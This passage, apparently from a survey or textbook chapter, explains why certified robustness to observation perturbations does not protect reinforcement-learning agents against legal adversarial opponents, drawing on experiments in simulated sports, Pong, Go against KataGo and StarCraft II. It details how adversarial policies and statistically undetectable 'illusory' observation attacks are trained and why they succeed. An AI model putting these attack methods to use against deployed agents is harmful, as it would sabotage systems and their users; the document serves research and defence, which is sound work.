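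Certifying how good an action is, instead of whether it changes, does not solve the problem either. CARRL, an earlier method that Li and colleagues summarise, computes a lower bound on each action's score over all observations in the ball and takes the action with the highest bound. These scores are the network's estimates of future reward, and Kumar and colleagues objected that bounding such an estimate does not bound the reward the agent actually receives. Future reward also depends on what the opponent does next. The network learned its estimates from play against particular opponents, so an action with a high score against them can be a poor choice against somebody else.

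A return certificate does concern actual reward, and it fails for a different reason. It remains true for play against the opponent used in certification, but a new opponent puts the victim in a different game. The certificate gives no information about the victim's return in that game, which may even be higher than before if the new opponent is weak.

Policies can depend heavily on their particular opponent, as in Pong, where the built-in opponent is a fixed program that follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 99% between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle. They found that one of their agents, built so that people can read its decision rules, largely ignored the ball and chose its moves mainly from the vertical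 distance between the two paddles.

They then tested both these agents and ordinary neural-network agents on two altered versions of the game. In one version, the opponent played as usual but its paddle was invisible. Scores fell to about the level of random play. Hiding the paddle is an observation change as the certificates define it, although a large one, because the true state and the opponent's behaviour stayed the same.

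In the other version, called LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The software does this by overwriting the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The agent still sees the game accurately, and a human player could stand still like this without breaking any rule. Blüml and colleagues report that changing the opponent's behaviour lowers the agents' performance, as hiding the opponent does, even though such an opponent should be no harder to beat for a player who watches the ball.

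Earlier researchers had suspected as much. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Maps of the inputs that influenced the agent's decisions suggested that it responded to little except its own paddle as the ball approached, and the paper concludes that it had overfitted to that opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents did better after training against an opponent that always tracked the ball than after training against one that tracked it only half the time. The paper suggests that the agents may have been using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, and considers them unsuitable for games against people.

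The tests that changed the game are stronger evidence than the maps. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents' maps sensibly highlighted the ball and both paddles, but did not reveal that performance would collapse once the opponent's paddle was hidden. None of these experiments used a certified agent, so they do not show how one would perform against a lazy opponent. But the Pong certificates of Zhang and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues also concern games against the built-in program, and they would be equally valid for an agent that relied on that program's usual behavior.

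### Two small games as illustrations

Two invented games show that neither inequality implies the other.

In a game of 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Before each round, the victim observes the opponent's previous hand. The victim always plays rock and the opponent present at certification always plays scissors, so the victim wins all 100 rounds. Because the victim ignores its observations, no change to them can affect its actions, whatever the norm. It therefore has a per-step certificate at every state and a return certificate of 100, both with infinite radius. If the opponent instead always plays paper, which the rules allow, the victim loses every round and its return is −100, even though every observation is truthful.

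A victim that picks each hand with probability one third also ignores its observations, so its return certificate also has an infinite radius. But its certified mean return against the scissors player is only 0, the same as its mean return against every other opponent.

| Victim | Certified return against scissors, any radius | Mean return against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 100 | −100 |
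| Random hands | 0 | 0 |

A developer who chose between these two by certified return would pick the one that an opponent can beat every time.

In the second game, which shows the reverse, the opponent picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The victim observes $x$ and must say whether it is left or right of 0.5, with 0.5 itself counting as right. The victim scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A victim that always answers correctly scores 1 against every possible opponent, so it is perfectly safe against legal play.

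The victim's certified radius at $x$ is $|x - 0.5|$, because a larger change can carry the observation across the boundary. The radius is 0.4 at $x = 0.9$, 0.01 at $x = 0.51$, and zero at the boundary. For any positive ε, an opponent can choose a number so close to 0.5 that an attacker who can change the observation by up to ε can make the victim answer wrongly. No certificate can then guarantee a return above 0 against that opponent.

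The opponent and the observation attacker can both move the observation from 0.49 to 0.51, but only the attacker's change is harmful. The opponent moves $x$ itself across the boundary, which changes the correct answer from left to right. The attacker changes only the observation, so the correct answer stays the same. Because the proof depends only on the observation, a certificate requires the victim's answer to stay the same in both cases, even though the victim should change its answer when $x$ has really crossed the boundary.

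Certified robustness can therefore force a mistake. A victim with a certified radius of 0.05 at $x = 0.49$ must give the same answer at 0.51, so it is wrong at one of the two points. If a developer required a radius of at least 0.05 at every $x$, the victim would have to give the same answer at 0 and 0.05, at 0.05 and 0.10, and so on up to 1. It would give one answer everywhere, and an opponent could beat it in every game by choosing a number on the other side.

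The same game shows why proving both inequalities is not enough. Suppose the certified opponent always picks 0.9. The correct victim then has a return certificate of 1 for ε = 0.3 and scores 1 against every opponent who leaves the observations alone. But if a new opponent picks 0.6 and an accomplice lowers the observation by 0.2, the victim sees 0.4 and answers wrongly.

### Why a larger ball does not help

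A defender of certificates might reply that the ball is too small. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the set $B(s)$ of permitted observations need not be a norm ball, so it could include every observation that any opponent could produce. The certificate would then seem to cover a blocker who lies down, since the set would include observations of that blocker.

But showing the victim such a picture does not put a blocker on the ground. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made this point in a useful form. If an attacker replaces each state $s$ by $h(s)$ in the victim's input, the victim behaves exactly as if it had a different policy:

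$$\pi_h(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$$

Altering observations therefore amounts to altering the victim's policy while leaving the environment alone. Zhang and colleagues relied on the same fact when they merged the policy and the attacker into a single policy to calculate its return. Everything the attacker can achieve is something that the victim could have done to itself with a bad enough policy against the same opponent:

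$$\min_{\delta} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha^0, \delta) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi_\alpha^0, 0)$$

The minimum on the left places no limit on the size of $\delta$, and $\pi'$ on the right ranges over every rule the victim could follow. The opponent follows the same fixed policy, $\pi_\alpha^0$, on both sides. It may react when the victim behaves strangely, but only according to that policy. The minimum therefore excludes states that arise only if the opponent acts differently. In rock-paper-scissors, no false observation shown to the rock player can make the scissors player show paper.

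Sun and colleagues pointed out that attacks on the victim's actions have the same structure, because overriding an action also amounts to changing the victim's policy. The ℓ0 certificates of ReCePS, which cover overridden actions, leave the opponent out for the same reason.

One test by Gleave and colleagues comes close to an infinite radius in practice, although they trained no certified agents. They replaced the numbers that tell the runner the blocker's position with constant values, so an attacker who altered those numbers before they were replaced could not affect the runner. Yet an ordinary blocker, which was not trained to exploit this runner, beat it in 78% of games, compared with 47% against the runner that could see. The runner was immune to false information about the blocker because it received no information about the blocker's position, which also left it unable to respond when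 a real one stood in its way.

An unlimited $B(s)$ also makes the test too strict. In the number game, the attacker could always show 0.5. If the victim says "right" with some fixed probability whenever it observes 0.5, an opponent can choose the side the victim names less often, so no policy can guarantee an average score above one half. A victim that reports the side it sees would fail this test even though it scores 1 against every legal opponent. Zhang and colleagues restricted $B(s)$ to states near the true one partly so that an altered observation would still carry some information.

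A model that includes opponents has to let the transition function vary, as *robust Markov decision processes* do. In these, which Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own model, the agent observes the true state and the environment may choose the worst transition probabilities from a given set. Researchers have mostly used them for uncertain physical quantities such as a robot's mass or the length of its limbs. To cover opponents, the set would have to contain $P_{\pi_\alpha}$ for every policy that the rules allow, including a blocker that lies down and one that runs in circles. Such a set is easy to write down, but the worst case over it is hard to calculate. Gleave and colleagues noted in 2019 that methods with formal guarantees against disturbances to the environment were practical only in simple environments, where the disturbance consisted of a few numbers.

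## How far legal play moves the observation

A per-step certificate covers an opponent's action only if the action moves the victim's observation by less than the certified radius. In that case, the victim does what it would have done anyway. Whether this ever happens depends on how far legal play moves observations.

### Natural and common observations

The runner's observation of a blocker on the ground is natural because it is accurate and the rules allow a blocker to lie down. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of allowed actions leads to it, and *common* if similar states occurred often in the victim's training. An adversarial policy exploits states that are reachable but not common.

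Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. A program that trained on a trillion games of 300 moves would see at most 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> of them. Networks can handle most new positions because these resemble positions from training, but some reachable positions resemble few that arise in ordinary play. One example is a position with a group of stones that loops around and connects to itself.

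Gleave and colleagues measured how unusual the victim's observations were when it played against their adversaries. They recorded the activity of 128 units in the victim's network over 20,000 time steps against an ordinary opponent, and fitted a probability model to the recordings. Under this model, the activity recorded against the adversarial policy was the least probable, and the activity recorded against an opponent that moved at random was only slightly more probable.

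But unfamiliar behavior alone seldom made the victims lose. In the blocking game and in sumo, an opponent that moved randomly won less than 1% of the time, and so did one whose joints exerted no force. In the penalty shoot-out, these opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. A robot that exerts no force collapses, and the runner usually beat it, so the runner can usually cope with a blocker on the ground. The runner fails when the blocker has been trained to adopt postures and movements that make it fail.

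Researchers have not always classified such attacks in the same way. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) mentions a second agent that learned to distract the victim visually instead of pushing it, and says that this agent "essentially becomes an observation model adversary". The victim does fail because of what it observes, but the label is misleading as a guide to defence, because the second agent has changed the true state and the victim observes it correctly.

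### Illusory attacks

An attacker can also do the opposite and give the victim false observations that look ordinary. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, pointed out that most observation attacks leave statistical traces. A victim that knows how its observations normally behave can notice the attack and switch to an emergency procedure. They therefore limited how detectable the attack is, instead of how large each change is:

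$$D_{KL}(\rho_0 \,\Vert\, \rho_\delta) \le \kappa$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, $\rho_\delta$ is the corresponding distribution under attack, and $\kappa$ is the permitted divergence between them. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test can detect the attack better than guessing.

Their simplest example has a single step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the victim has to choose the action that suits the state. Its expected return is 1 without an attack. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so the attack is detectable. An undetectable attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A in half of the episodes in which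 the state is B. The victim still observes A a third of the time, because half of 2/3 is 1/3. The victim's expected return is then 1/6, so the undetectable attack does slightly less damage than the detectable one.

| | Resembles ordinary play | Does not resemble ordinary play |
|---|---|---|
| True observation | Ordinary opponent | Adversarial policy |
| False observation | Illusory attack | Large, conspicuous alteration |

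The two kinds of attack need different defences. Checking the sensor exposes an illusory attack, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware. The same check finds no fault when a blocker lies down. A detector of unusual observations might raise an alarm, but the observation is already accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and the victim still has to choose an action.

### One stone in Go

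KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its network receives the board as a stack of grids, called *planes*, with one number for each point. Two of these planes record the stones. The first has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone, the second has a 1 wherever the opponent does, and all other entries are 0.

Adding one stone changes one entry from 0 to 1, which is a distance of 1 in ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ alike. Other changes to the board give the following distances:

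| Change to the board | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stone added | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One stone moved or recoloured | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| $k$ stones added | $k$ | $\sqrt{k}$ | 1 |
| One stone added, capturing 50 | 51 | 7.14 | 1 |

The ℓ∞ column shows that this norm is useless for Go, because no radius separates the boards an opponent could create with the next move from the rest. An ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1 contains no other board, only inputs that no game can produce, such as a point with three tenths of a stone on it. At radius 1, the ball contains every board.

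Zhang and colleagues certified Atari agents against ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255, on inputs that also run from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues describe changes above 5/255 in video games as strong and say that existing methods struggle with them. Placing a Go stone changes an input by 1, which is 51 times as large as 5/255.

The ℓ2 norm at least grows with the number of stones changed, but certified ℓ2 radii are also small. In Ahmed's path-finding task, the best training method gave a mean radius of 0.141. If the robots' grids mark a teammate with a 1 and an empty cell with a 0, a teammate that takes one ordinary step within view changes two entries, for a distance of 1.41, ten times the mean certified radius.

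Return certificates face a further difficulty because stones stay on the board. If an opponent's extra stone remains for 100 of the victim's turns, it changes 100 observations by 1 each, for a total ℓ2 change of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. To guarantee that a victim that wins 95% of its games would still win at least 74%, the bound of Kumar and colleagues would require noise with a standard deviation of 10, ten times the difference between a stone and an empty point. Even then, the certificate would only cover cases where the victim observes an extra stone that isn't on the board.

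KataGo's full input makes these distances larger. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced the program, lists 18 planes and 10 further numbers that describe the game as a whole:

| Planes | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points that are on the board |
| 2 | Own stones and opponent's stones |
| 3 | Stones with one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | Points where the rule against repeating positions forbids a move |
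| 5 | The locations of the last five moves |
| 3 | Stones that a forced chase, or *ladder*, can capture, now and one and two turns ago |
| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | Areas that are safe for either player even if that player always passes |

Suppose the opponent can either play a stone in an empty part of the centre or pass. Playing the stone changes one entry in the stone planes and one in the plane for the most recent move. Passing instead sets one of the ten further numbers, which records that the last move was a pass. The two resulting inputs therefore differ in at least three entries, so the ℓ2 distance between them is at least 1.73. If the opponent chooses between two points in that empty area instead, the inputs differ in at least four entries and the distance is at least 2.

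The distance grows quickly when a move is near other stones. A move that reduces a group of ten stones from three liberties to two changes 20 entries in the liberty planes alone, because all ten stones leave one plane and enter another. The ℓ2 distance between the board after this move and the board after a move far away is then at least $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. The ℓ∞ distance between the boards is still at least 1, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius less than 1 contains no other board, whether it is measured on the full input or only on the stone planes.

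### A blocker on the ground

For the humanoid robots, the distance has to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues trained and attacked robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that also runs the blocking game, and measured ℓ∞ distance on normalised observations. Normalising usually means subtracting a coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a radius of 0.1 lets each coordinate move by a tenth of its standard deviation. Their Humanoid task has only one robot, with a state of 376 numbers, so the comparison below uses only their unit of measurement.

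Gleave and colleagues report that 24 of the runner's inputs in the blocking game describe the position of the blocker's joints. An input such as the height of the blocker's torso should be near one end of its range when the blocker stands and near the other end when it lies flat. A quantity that stays within a range of length $L$ has a standard deviation of at most $L/2$, so going from one end of the range to the other changes it by at least two standard deviations, whatever the robot's dimensions.

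Two is the minimum, and it applies only if blockers in the training data spent half their time on the ground. Suppose instead that the torso was at its upper height 99% of the time and one metre lower for the remaining 1%. The standard deviation is then

$$1\ \text{m} \times \sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.10\ \text{m}$$

and lying down moves this one coordinate by about ten standard deviations. On this rough estimate, the blocker ends up between 20 and 100 times outside a ball of radius 0.1. Rarer falls in the training data would put it further out still.

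A developer could enlarge the ball to a radius of 2 or more, but ordinary blockers would then probably beat the runner more often, as they did the runner that could not see them. Whatever a coordinate's distribution, at least three quarters of its values lie within two standard deviations of its average, so a ball of radius 2 around an average observation would contain a large part of normal play, including blockers well to the left and well to the right. A runner that acted almost identically throughout this ball would hardly react to the blocker's position.

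### Nearby positions that need different moves

Go gives a more exact example of how a larger ball can make a policy play worse. Suppose a large Black group has two liberties left and White fills one of them. Black must usually save the group at once. If White instead plays on the far side of the board, Black may have a better move than defending the group. The two boards differ only in the location of one stone, an ℓ2 distance of 1.41 on the stone planes. A policy with a certified radius larger than 1.41 at either board must choose the same move on both.

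Wang and colleagues describe a game in which one stone made the difference. KataGo, playing Black, had a large group in danger. Until move 189, a stone at one point would still have saved the group and won the game by a wide margin. The researchers thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find that move. After the move actually played, the group could not be saved.

Requiring a large radius everywhere leads to an absurd result, as it did in the number game. If the policy's action stays the same throughout an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 on the stone planes around every board, the policy must pass on every turn. Any board can be reduced to the empty board by removing one stone at a time, and each position along the way is legal because removing a stone can only give its neighbours more liberties. Each removal is a step of length 1, so the policy must choose the same action on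 every board. That action must be a pass, because every point is occupied on some boards.

Some nearby boards, however, do call for the same move, and many versions of KataGo's network still evaluate them very differently. Wang and colleagues showed this with a position from a real game in which one of the authors had surrounded a looping group of KataGo's stones. They changed the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. This changed the score by at most one point and did not change the winner, the fate of any group, the liberty counts or the best next moves.

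The researchers also compared activity inside the network on the two boards. It was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in two further pairs, one built by hand and the other adapted from a game against the adversary. In a control pair whose loop was already broken in both positions, swapping a stone had no such effect, so the difference comes from the loop rather than from the swap itself. These differences are a symptom, and the researchers caution that the cause may lie in earlier layers.

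Recolouring the stone also changes the stone planes by 1.41. A good policy keeps its move when the loop breaks but changes it when the threatened group loses a liberty. Both changes are the same size, so the distance does not show which response is right. Wang and colleagues report that David Wu, KataGo's creator, spent hours adding contrasting training positions to correct this weakness. In these positions, the same group had different numbers of liberties and therefore needed different treatment.

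### Adding meaningless stones

The nearest thing to a small ball in Go comes from Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They limited the ℓ0 distance by adding at most two stones to a recorded position. Each added stone also had to be *meaningless*, which they defined as having about the same effect on the chances of winning as a pass.

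To decide this, the researchers used a second program, the *examiner*. It was KataGo itself, searching 800 positions before each move (800 "visits"). The examiner had to rate the original and altered boards within 10 percentage points of each other. Because the same stones might mislead the examiner, the researchers also made it consider the best move from the original board. They allowed extra stones only inside areas that one player already controlled, where people can easily check that a stone changes nothing.

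An attack on KataGo's move counted as successful if the program chose a good move on the original board but, on the altered board, chose one that the examiner rated at least 50 percentage points worse. A separate attack targeted the program's estimate of its chances of winning. An average game had about 600,000 altered boards to search. The method worked backwards from the end of the game and used the slow examiner only when a quick test suggested a possible success.

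Without search, KataGo's network chose a losing move after one or two added stones in 92% of games. With 50 visits, on 19 self-play games of AlphaGo Zero, the results were as follows:

| Attack on KataGo with 50 visits | One stone | One or two stones |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the chances of winning | 53% | 58% |
| Chosen move | 21% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo plays a losing move in 58% of games, but in the detailed results that figure is for the attack on the estimate. With only 19 games, the difference between 58% and 68% is two games.

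The paper also describes its 90% figure in two ways. In the abstract, it is the share of examples that led to an obviously inferior move. In the study itself, it is the share of 100 randomly chosen examples in which three amateur players could quickly confirm that the added stones were meaningless. When the players judged the moves, they recognised all of the network's errors but only 70% of those made with search, which removed some of the plain blunders and left subtler ones.

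These boards are legal, and the stones are really on them, so this is not an observation attack. But an opponent could not normally produce them, because the victim's policy determines half of the moves. Adding two stones means adding one of each colour, so the victim must have placed one of them. Adding one stone requires a pass to keep the turn order, and either the stone or the pass is the victim's move. Wang and colleagues object that the move history therefore shows the victim choosing a seemingly poor move on its previous turn. They add that an attacker who could dictate the victim's moves could win more easily, for example by making it resign.

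The move history also adds to the distance. Two added stones change two entries in KataGo's stone planes. They also shift all five planes that record recent moves, which changes ten more entries if the locations are all different. The total is at least 12 entries, an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5, and most of those entries record move history rather than the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues found that the attack often succeeded because the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's output over two orders of the recent moves, the success rate with one stone fell from 84% to 58% in their test on the network without search.

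KataGo was much harder to mislead in lopsided games. When the recorded games were between KataGo and a weaker version of itself limited to five visits, the one-stone attack on the network's move failed in all 20. Lan and colleagues suggest that the winner of such a game may be too obvious for a small change to matter. The adversaries in Wang and colleagues' work win by capturing a looping group in games that KataGo rates as almost certain wins for itself, so resisting meaningless stones in such games does little to protect it against these adversaries.

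### When the ball covers the other agent

The mismatch between certified radii and legal play is much smaller when the observation is another agent's position. In the collision-avoidance task of Everett and colleagues, the victim, a simulated robot, moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of direction, up to 30 degrees either way. It must reach its goal without hitting a second agent. An observation attacker may shift that agent's apparent position by a limited amount.

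Their method, CARRL, picks the action with the best guaranteed score over a ball, here one around the other agent's observed position. Suppose going straight scores between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on where the other agent really is, and swerving scores between 0.5 and 0.6. CARRL swerves because that guarantees 0.5 rather than 0.1. It also certifies the most the robot could have lost by not knowing the true position, here 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the network's own scores.

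The ball can have a separate radius for each coordinate, so a developer can widen it for the other agent's position and leave the robot's knowledge of its own speed exact. An opponent that moves at a speed of at most $v$ must be within a distance $vt$ of where it started after a time $t$. A ball with that radius contains every position the opponent could have reached, whatever its intentions.

Everett and colleagues fix only the robot's own speed at 1 metre per second. If the other agent is equally fast, and the robot decides every 0.2 seconds, to take an example, the required radius grows as follows:

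| Time ahead | Radius | Area of possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.2 m | 0.13 m² |
| 1 second | 1 m | 3.1 m² |
| 5 seconds | 5 m | 79 m² |

For a single step, a ball of radius 0.2 metres is small enough to leave the robot useful choices. An ℓ∞ ball is a square here, so its corners are 0.28 metres from the centre, farther than the other agent could move. Over five seconds, the radius grows to 5 metres, which makes the area 625 times as large. Since the robot moves as well, it could collide in that time with any agent that starts within 10 metres. Treating every such position as possible would rule out most routes through a crowd.

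Because the robot observes the other agent again at every step, it can plan with the small ball each time instead of the five-metre one. But the guarantee then covers only one step. A hostile agent could approach so that the robot has an acceptable action at every step until it is in a corner and has none left.

The scores are supposed to account for such later consequences, but the network learned them among agents that stood still, ignored the robot or followed one of two collision-avoidance policies. Everett and colleagues note that the scores partly reflect how cooperative the other agent is. An agent that tries to cause a collision may make those scores wrong even if it starts inside the ball. The researchers discuss adversarial behaviour by a second agent only briefly and otherwise leave it outside the scope of their work.

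## Opponents that beat trained agents in simulated sports and traffic

An opponent can move a victim's observations far outside any certified ball without breaking the rules. Gleave and colleagues tested whether well-trained victims still respond sensibly to such observations, using robots that had trained against opponents for hundreds of millions of steps. Most of the robots lost regularly to adversaries that made little attempt to play the game.

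### The games and the attack

The experiments used four of the games that Bansal and colleagues had built in the MuJoCo physics simulator:

| Game | Bodies | Task | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoids | A runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to prevent it | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | Humanoids | A kicker shoots at a goal and a goalkeeper tries to save the shot | 3 kickers |
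| Sumo Humans | Humanoids | Each player tries to stay standing until the other has fallen | 3 wrestlers |
| Sumo Ants | Four-legged robots | As in Sumo Humans | 4 wrestlers |

Gleave and colleagues used policies published by Bansal and colleagues as the victims. These policies had trained by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

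The adversaries learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. They received no extra reward for confusing the victim or lying down. The attackers had no access to the victims' weights. They trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starts, kept the best one, and measured its win rate over 1,000 games.

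Gleave and colleagues also changed one rule of the sumo games. Originally, a player who fell before any contact earned a draw. They counted this as a loss, so that an adversary could win if the victim fell over by itself.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also stayed on the ground without touching the victim, and it beat the median kicker more often than the best ordinary goalkeeper did.

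In Sumo Humans, a player who lies down loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the arena instead. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won.

The random and motionless opponents described earlier almost never won in You Shall Not Pass or in sumo, so the adversaries' training mattered there. The evidence from Kick and Defend is weaker. The same opponents won up to half the games in some match-ups, because a kicker who misses the goal loses even to a goalkeeper who does nothing.

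The victims could beat a range of opponents, so Gleave and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that the victims had learned to rely on one familiar opponent, as the Pong agents had.

### A victim that cannot see its opponent

An adversary lying on the ground might make a runner fall by getting in its way. It might also do so by adopting a posture that leads the runner's policy to choose bad movements. To separate these explanations, Gleave and colleagues used the blind runner described earlier, which could not see the blocker but could still collide with it. The blocker's win rates were:

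| Blocker | Against the runner that sees it | Against the blind runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

A blind runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Obstruction should have worked at least as well on a blind runner as on one that could see, so the adversary beat the sighted runner through what that runner observed, even though all of those observations were true.

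This result explains how one adversary wins, but it does not show that blinding a runner protects it from other adversaries. Gleave and colleagues tested both runners against the same adversary and did not train a new one against the blind runner. A new adversary could stand in the way, as the ordinary blocker already did with some success.

The table also shows that neither runner is better against both blockers, since seeing the blocker helps against the ordinary one but hurts against the adversary. An ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with more information, because it can ignore it, but the trained runner had not learned when to ignore the blocker. Gleave suggests that self-play may have left this weakness in place because the best policy depends on the opponent, whereas self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its current opponents is better in general.

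Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, repeated the test with their own adversaries, trained by the same method. Blinding the victim to the adversary raised its share of wins and draws from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. Gleave and colleagues had described the trend as similar across their games, but seeing the adversary made little difference to the sumo victim that Guo and colleagues chose, perhaps because a kneeling robot is hard to push over.

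### Fewer joints and unusual activity

Image classifiers tend to be easier to fool when they have more inputs. Gleave and colleagues expected policies to be easier to fool when the adversary could influence more of the victim's inputs. In sumo, the positions of the opponent's joints take up 24 inputs for a humanoid but only 15 for a four-legged "ant". As expected, the adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants.

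But this compares only two bodies, and they differ in more than their number of joints. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so a bad movement is less likely to make it lose. A better test would keep the body the same and hide some of the opponent's joints from the victim.

Unusual activity inside a victim's network also cannot by itself explain why the victim loses. The random opponent produced activity almost as improbable as the adversary's but rarely won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even two ordinary opponents that were not used to fit the probability model produced activity as improbable as the random opponent's.

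Gleave and colleagues also mapped one kicker's network activity in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar patterns close together. The kicker's activity against the adversary was clearly separate from its activity against an ordinary goalkeeper, and more spread out from one time step to the next. The researchers tried eight t-SNE settings and chose the one that gave the clearest picture, so the map illustrates the difference but adds little independent evidence for it.

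### Retraining the runner

An obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in two ways in the game You Shall Not Pass, each for 20 million steps. They trained one victim runner only against the adversary, and another against the adversary in about half its games and an ordinary blocker in the rest.

Both runners learned to beat the old adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% (the paper also gives 86%) to about 10%. The runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed training kept more of that ability, but the ordinary blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

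Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries beat them at least as often as the old adversary had beaten the original runner, and they also beat the original runner. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the old adversary had made it fall without touching it.

Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign of progress, because an adversary that has to trip its victim can no longer win through confusion alone. Tripping is even further from what an observation-norm certificate covers. The runner may observe the blocker's leg accurately and choose the same action under every small observation change, but it still falls if that action takes it into the leg.

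### Beyond zero-sum games

An attacker who maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's if the game is zero-sum. Many games are not, because they give both players points along the way or penalise both for a draw. In such games, an adversary can improve its own score without harming the victim much. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference between the two players' expected returns:

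$$\max_{\pi_\alpha} \left[ V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s) \right]$$

Here $V_\alpha(s)$ and $V_\nu(s)$ are the expected returns of the adversary and the victim from state $s$. The adversary cannot see the victim's observations, so it estimates both returns from its own observations, with two separate networks. But it must know the victim's reward at each step, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because rewards usually depend on visible events, such as units destroyed.

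To find out which actions hurt the victim, the method uses the victim's *advantage* $A_\nu(s, a_\alpha)$. This is how much better or worse off the victim can expect to be if the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$ instead of following its current policy. If the adversary changes its policy from $\pi_\alpha$ to $\pi_\alpha'$, the victim's expected return changes by

$$V_\nu^{\pi_\alpha'}(s) - V_\nu^{\pi_\alpha}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\nu^{\pi_\alpha}(s_t, a_{\alpha,t})\right]$$

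Each update therefore favours actions with a high advantage for the adversary and a low one for the victim. Guo and colleagues also tried to prove that the difference between the returns never shrinks between updates. Their derivation subtracts two error terms that should be added together, so the stated guarantee does not follow. The experiments do not depend on this guarantee, because the final algorithm replaces the error terms with PPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

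The gain was largest in the strategy game StarCraft II. Guo and colleagues trained a victim that won more than 94% of its games against each of the game's built-in programs. An adversary trained by the older method beat this victim 31% of the time, and one trained by the new method beat it 98% of the time. Blinding the victim to the new adversary helped much less than in You Shall Not Pass or Kick and Defend, raising the victim's share of wins and draws only from 2% to 24%. Most of this adversary's success therefore did not depend on what the victim saw of it, and it may have won largely by playing well against this particular victim.

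Retraining the StarCraft victim against one adversary did not necessarily protect it against another. A victim retrained against the older kind of adversary avoided defeat in 4% of its games against the new kind. A victim retrained against the new kind avoided defeat in 89% of its games against that kind and 99% against the older one.

In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues kept the original rule that a player who falls before any contact earns a draw. Their adversary learned to jump off the arena at once, and so avoided defeat in about 88% of games. A draw gives each player −1,000, the same as a loss, so an adversary that considers only its own reward has no reason to prefer a draw. It would prefer one if it considered the difference between the two players' rewards, which is −2,000 after a loss and 0 after a draw.

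*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) gave the adversary predictions of the victim's next actions as extra input. The predictions came from a second network that learned to imitate the victim while the adversary and victim played.

### When a loss reveals a weakness

The jumping ant shows that an attack can succeed without revealing any fault in the victim. No policy could win that game unless the victim can touch its opponent before the jump, so the fault lies in the rules.

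In a two-player zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees each player at least the value of the game, so a policy that does worse than this against some opponent has a weakness. The runner's win rate fell from 53% against the ordinary blocker to 14% against the adversary, which proves that the runner and the ordinary blocker were not in equilibrium. It doesn't prove that the runner has a weakness, because nobody knows the value of You Shall Not Pass. In principle, even a perfect runner might be able to guarantee only 14%, and the ordinary blocker might have been too weak. This is hard to believe, though, because the blind runner won 99% of the time against the adversary, which shows how little the adversary does to obstruct a runner.

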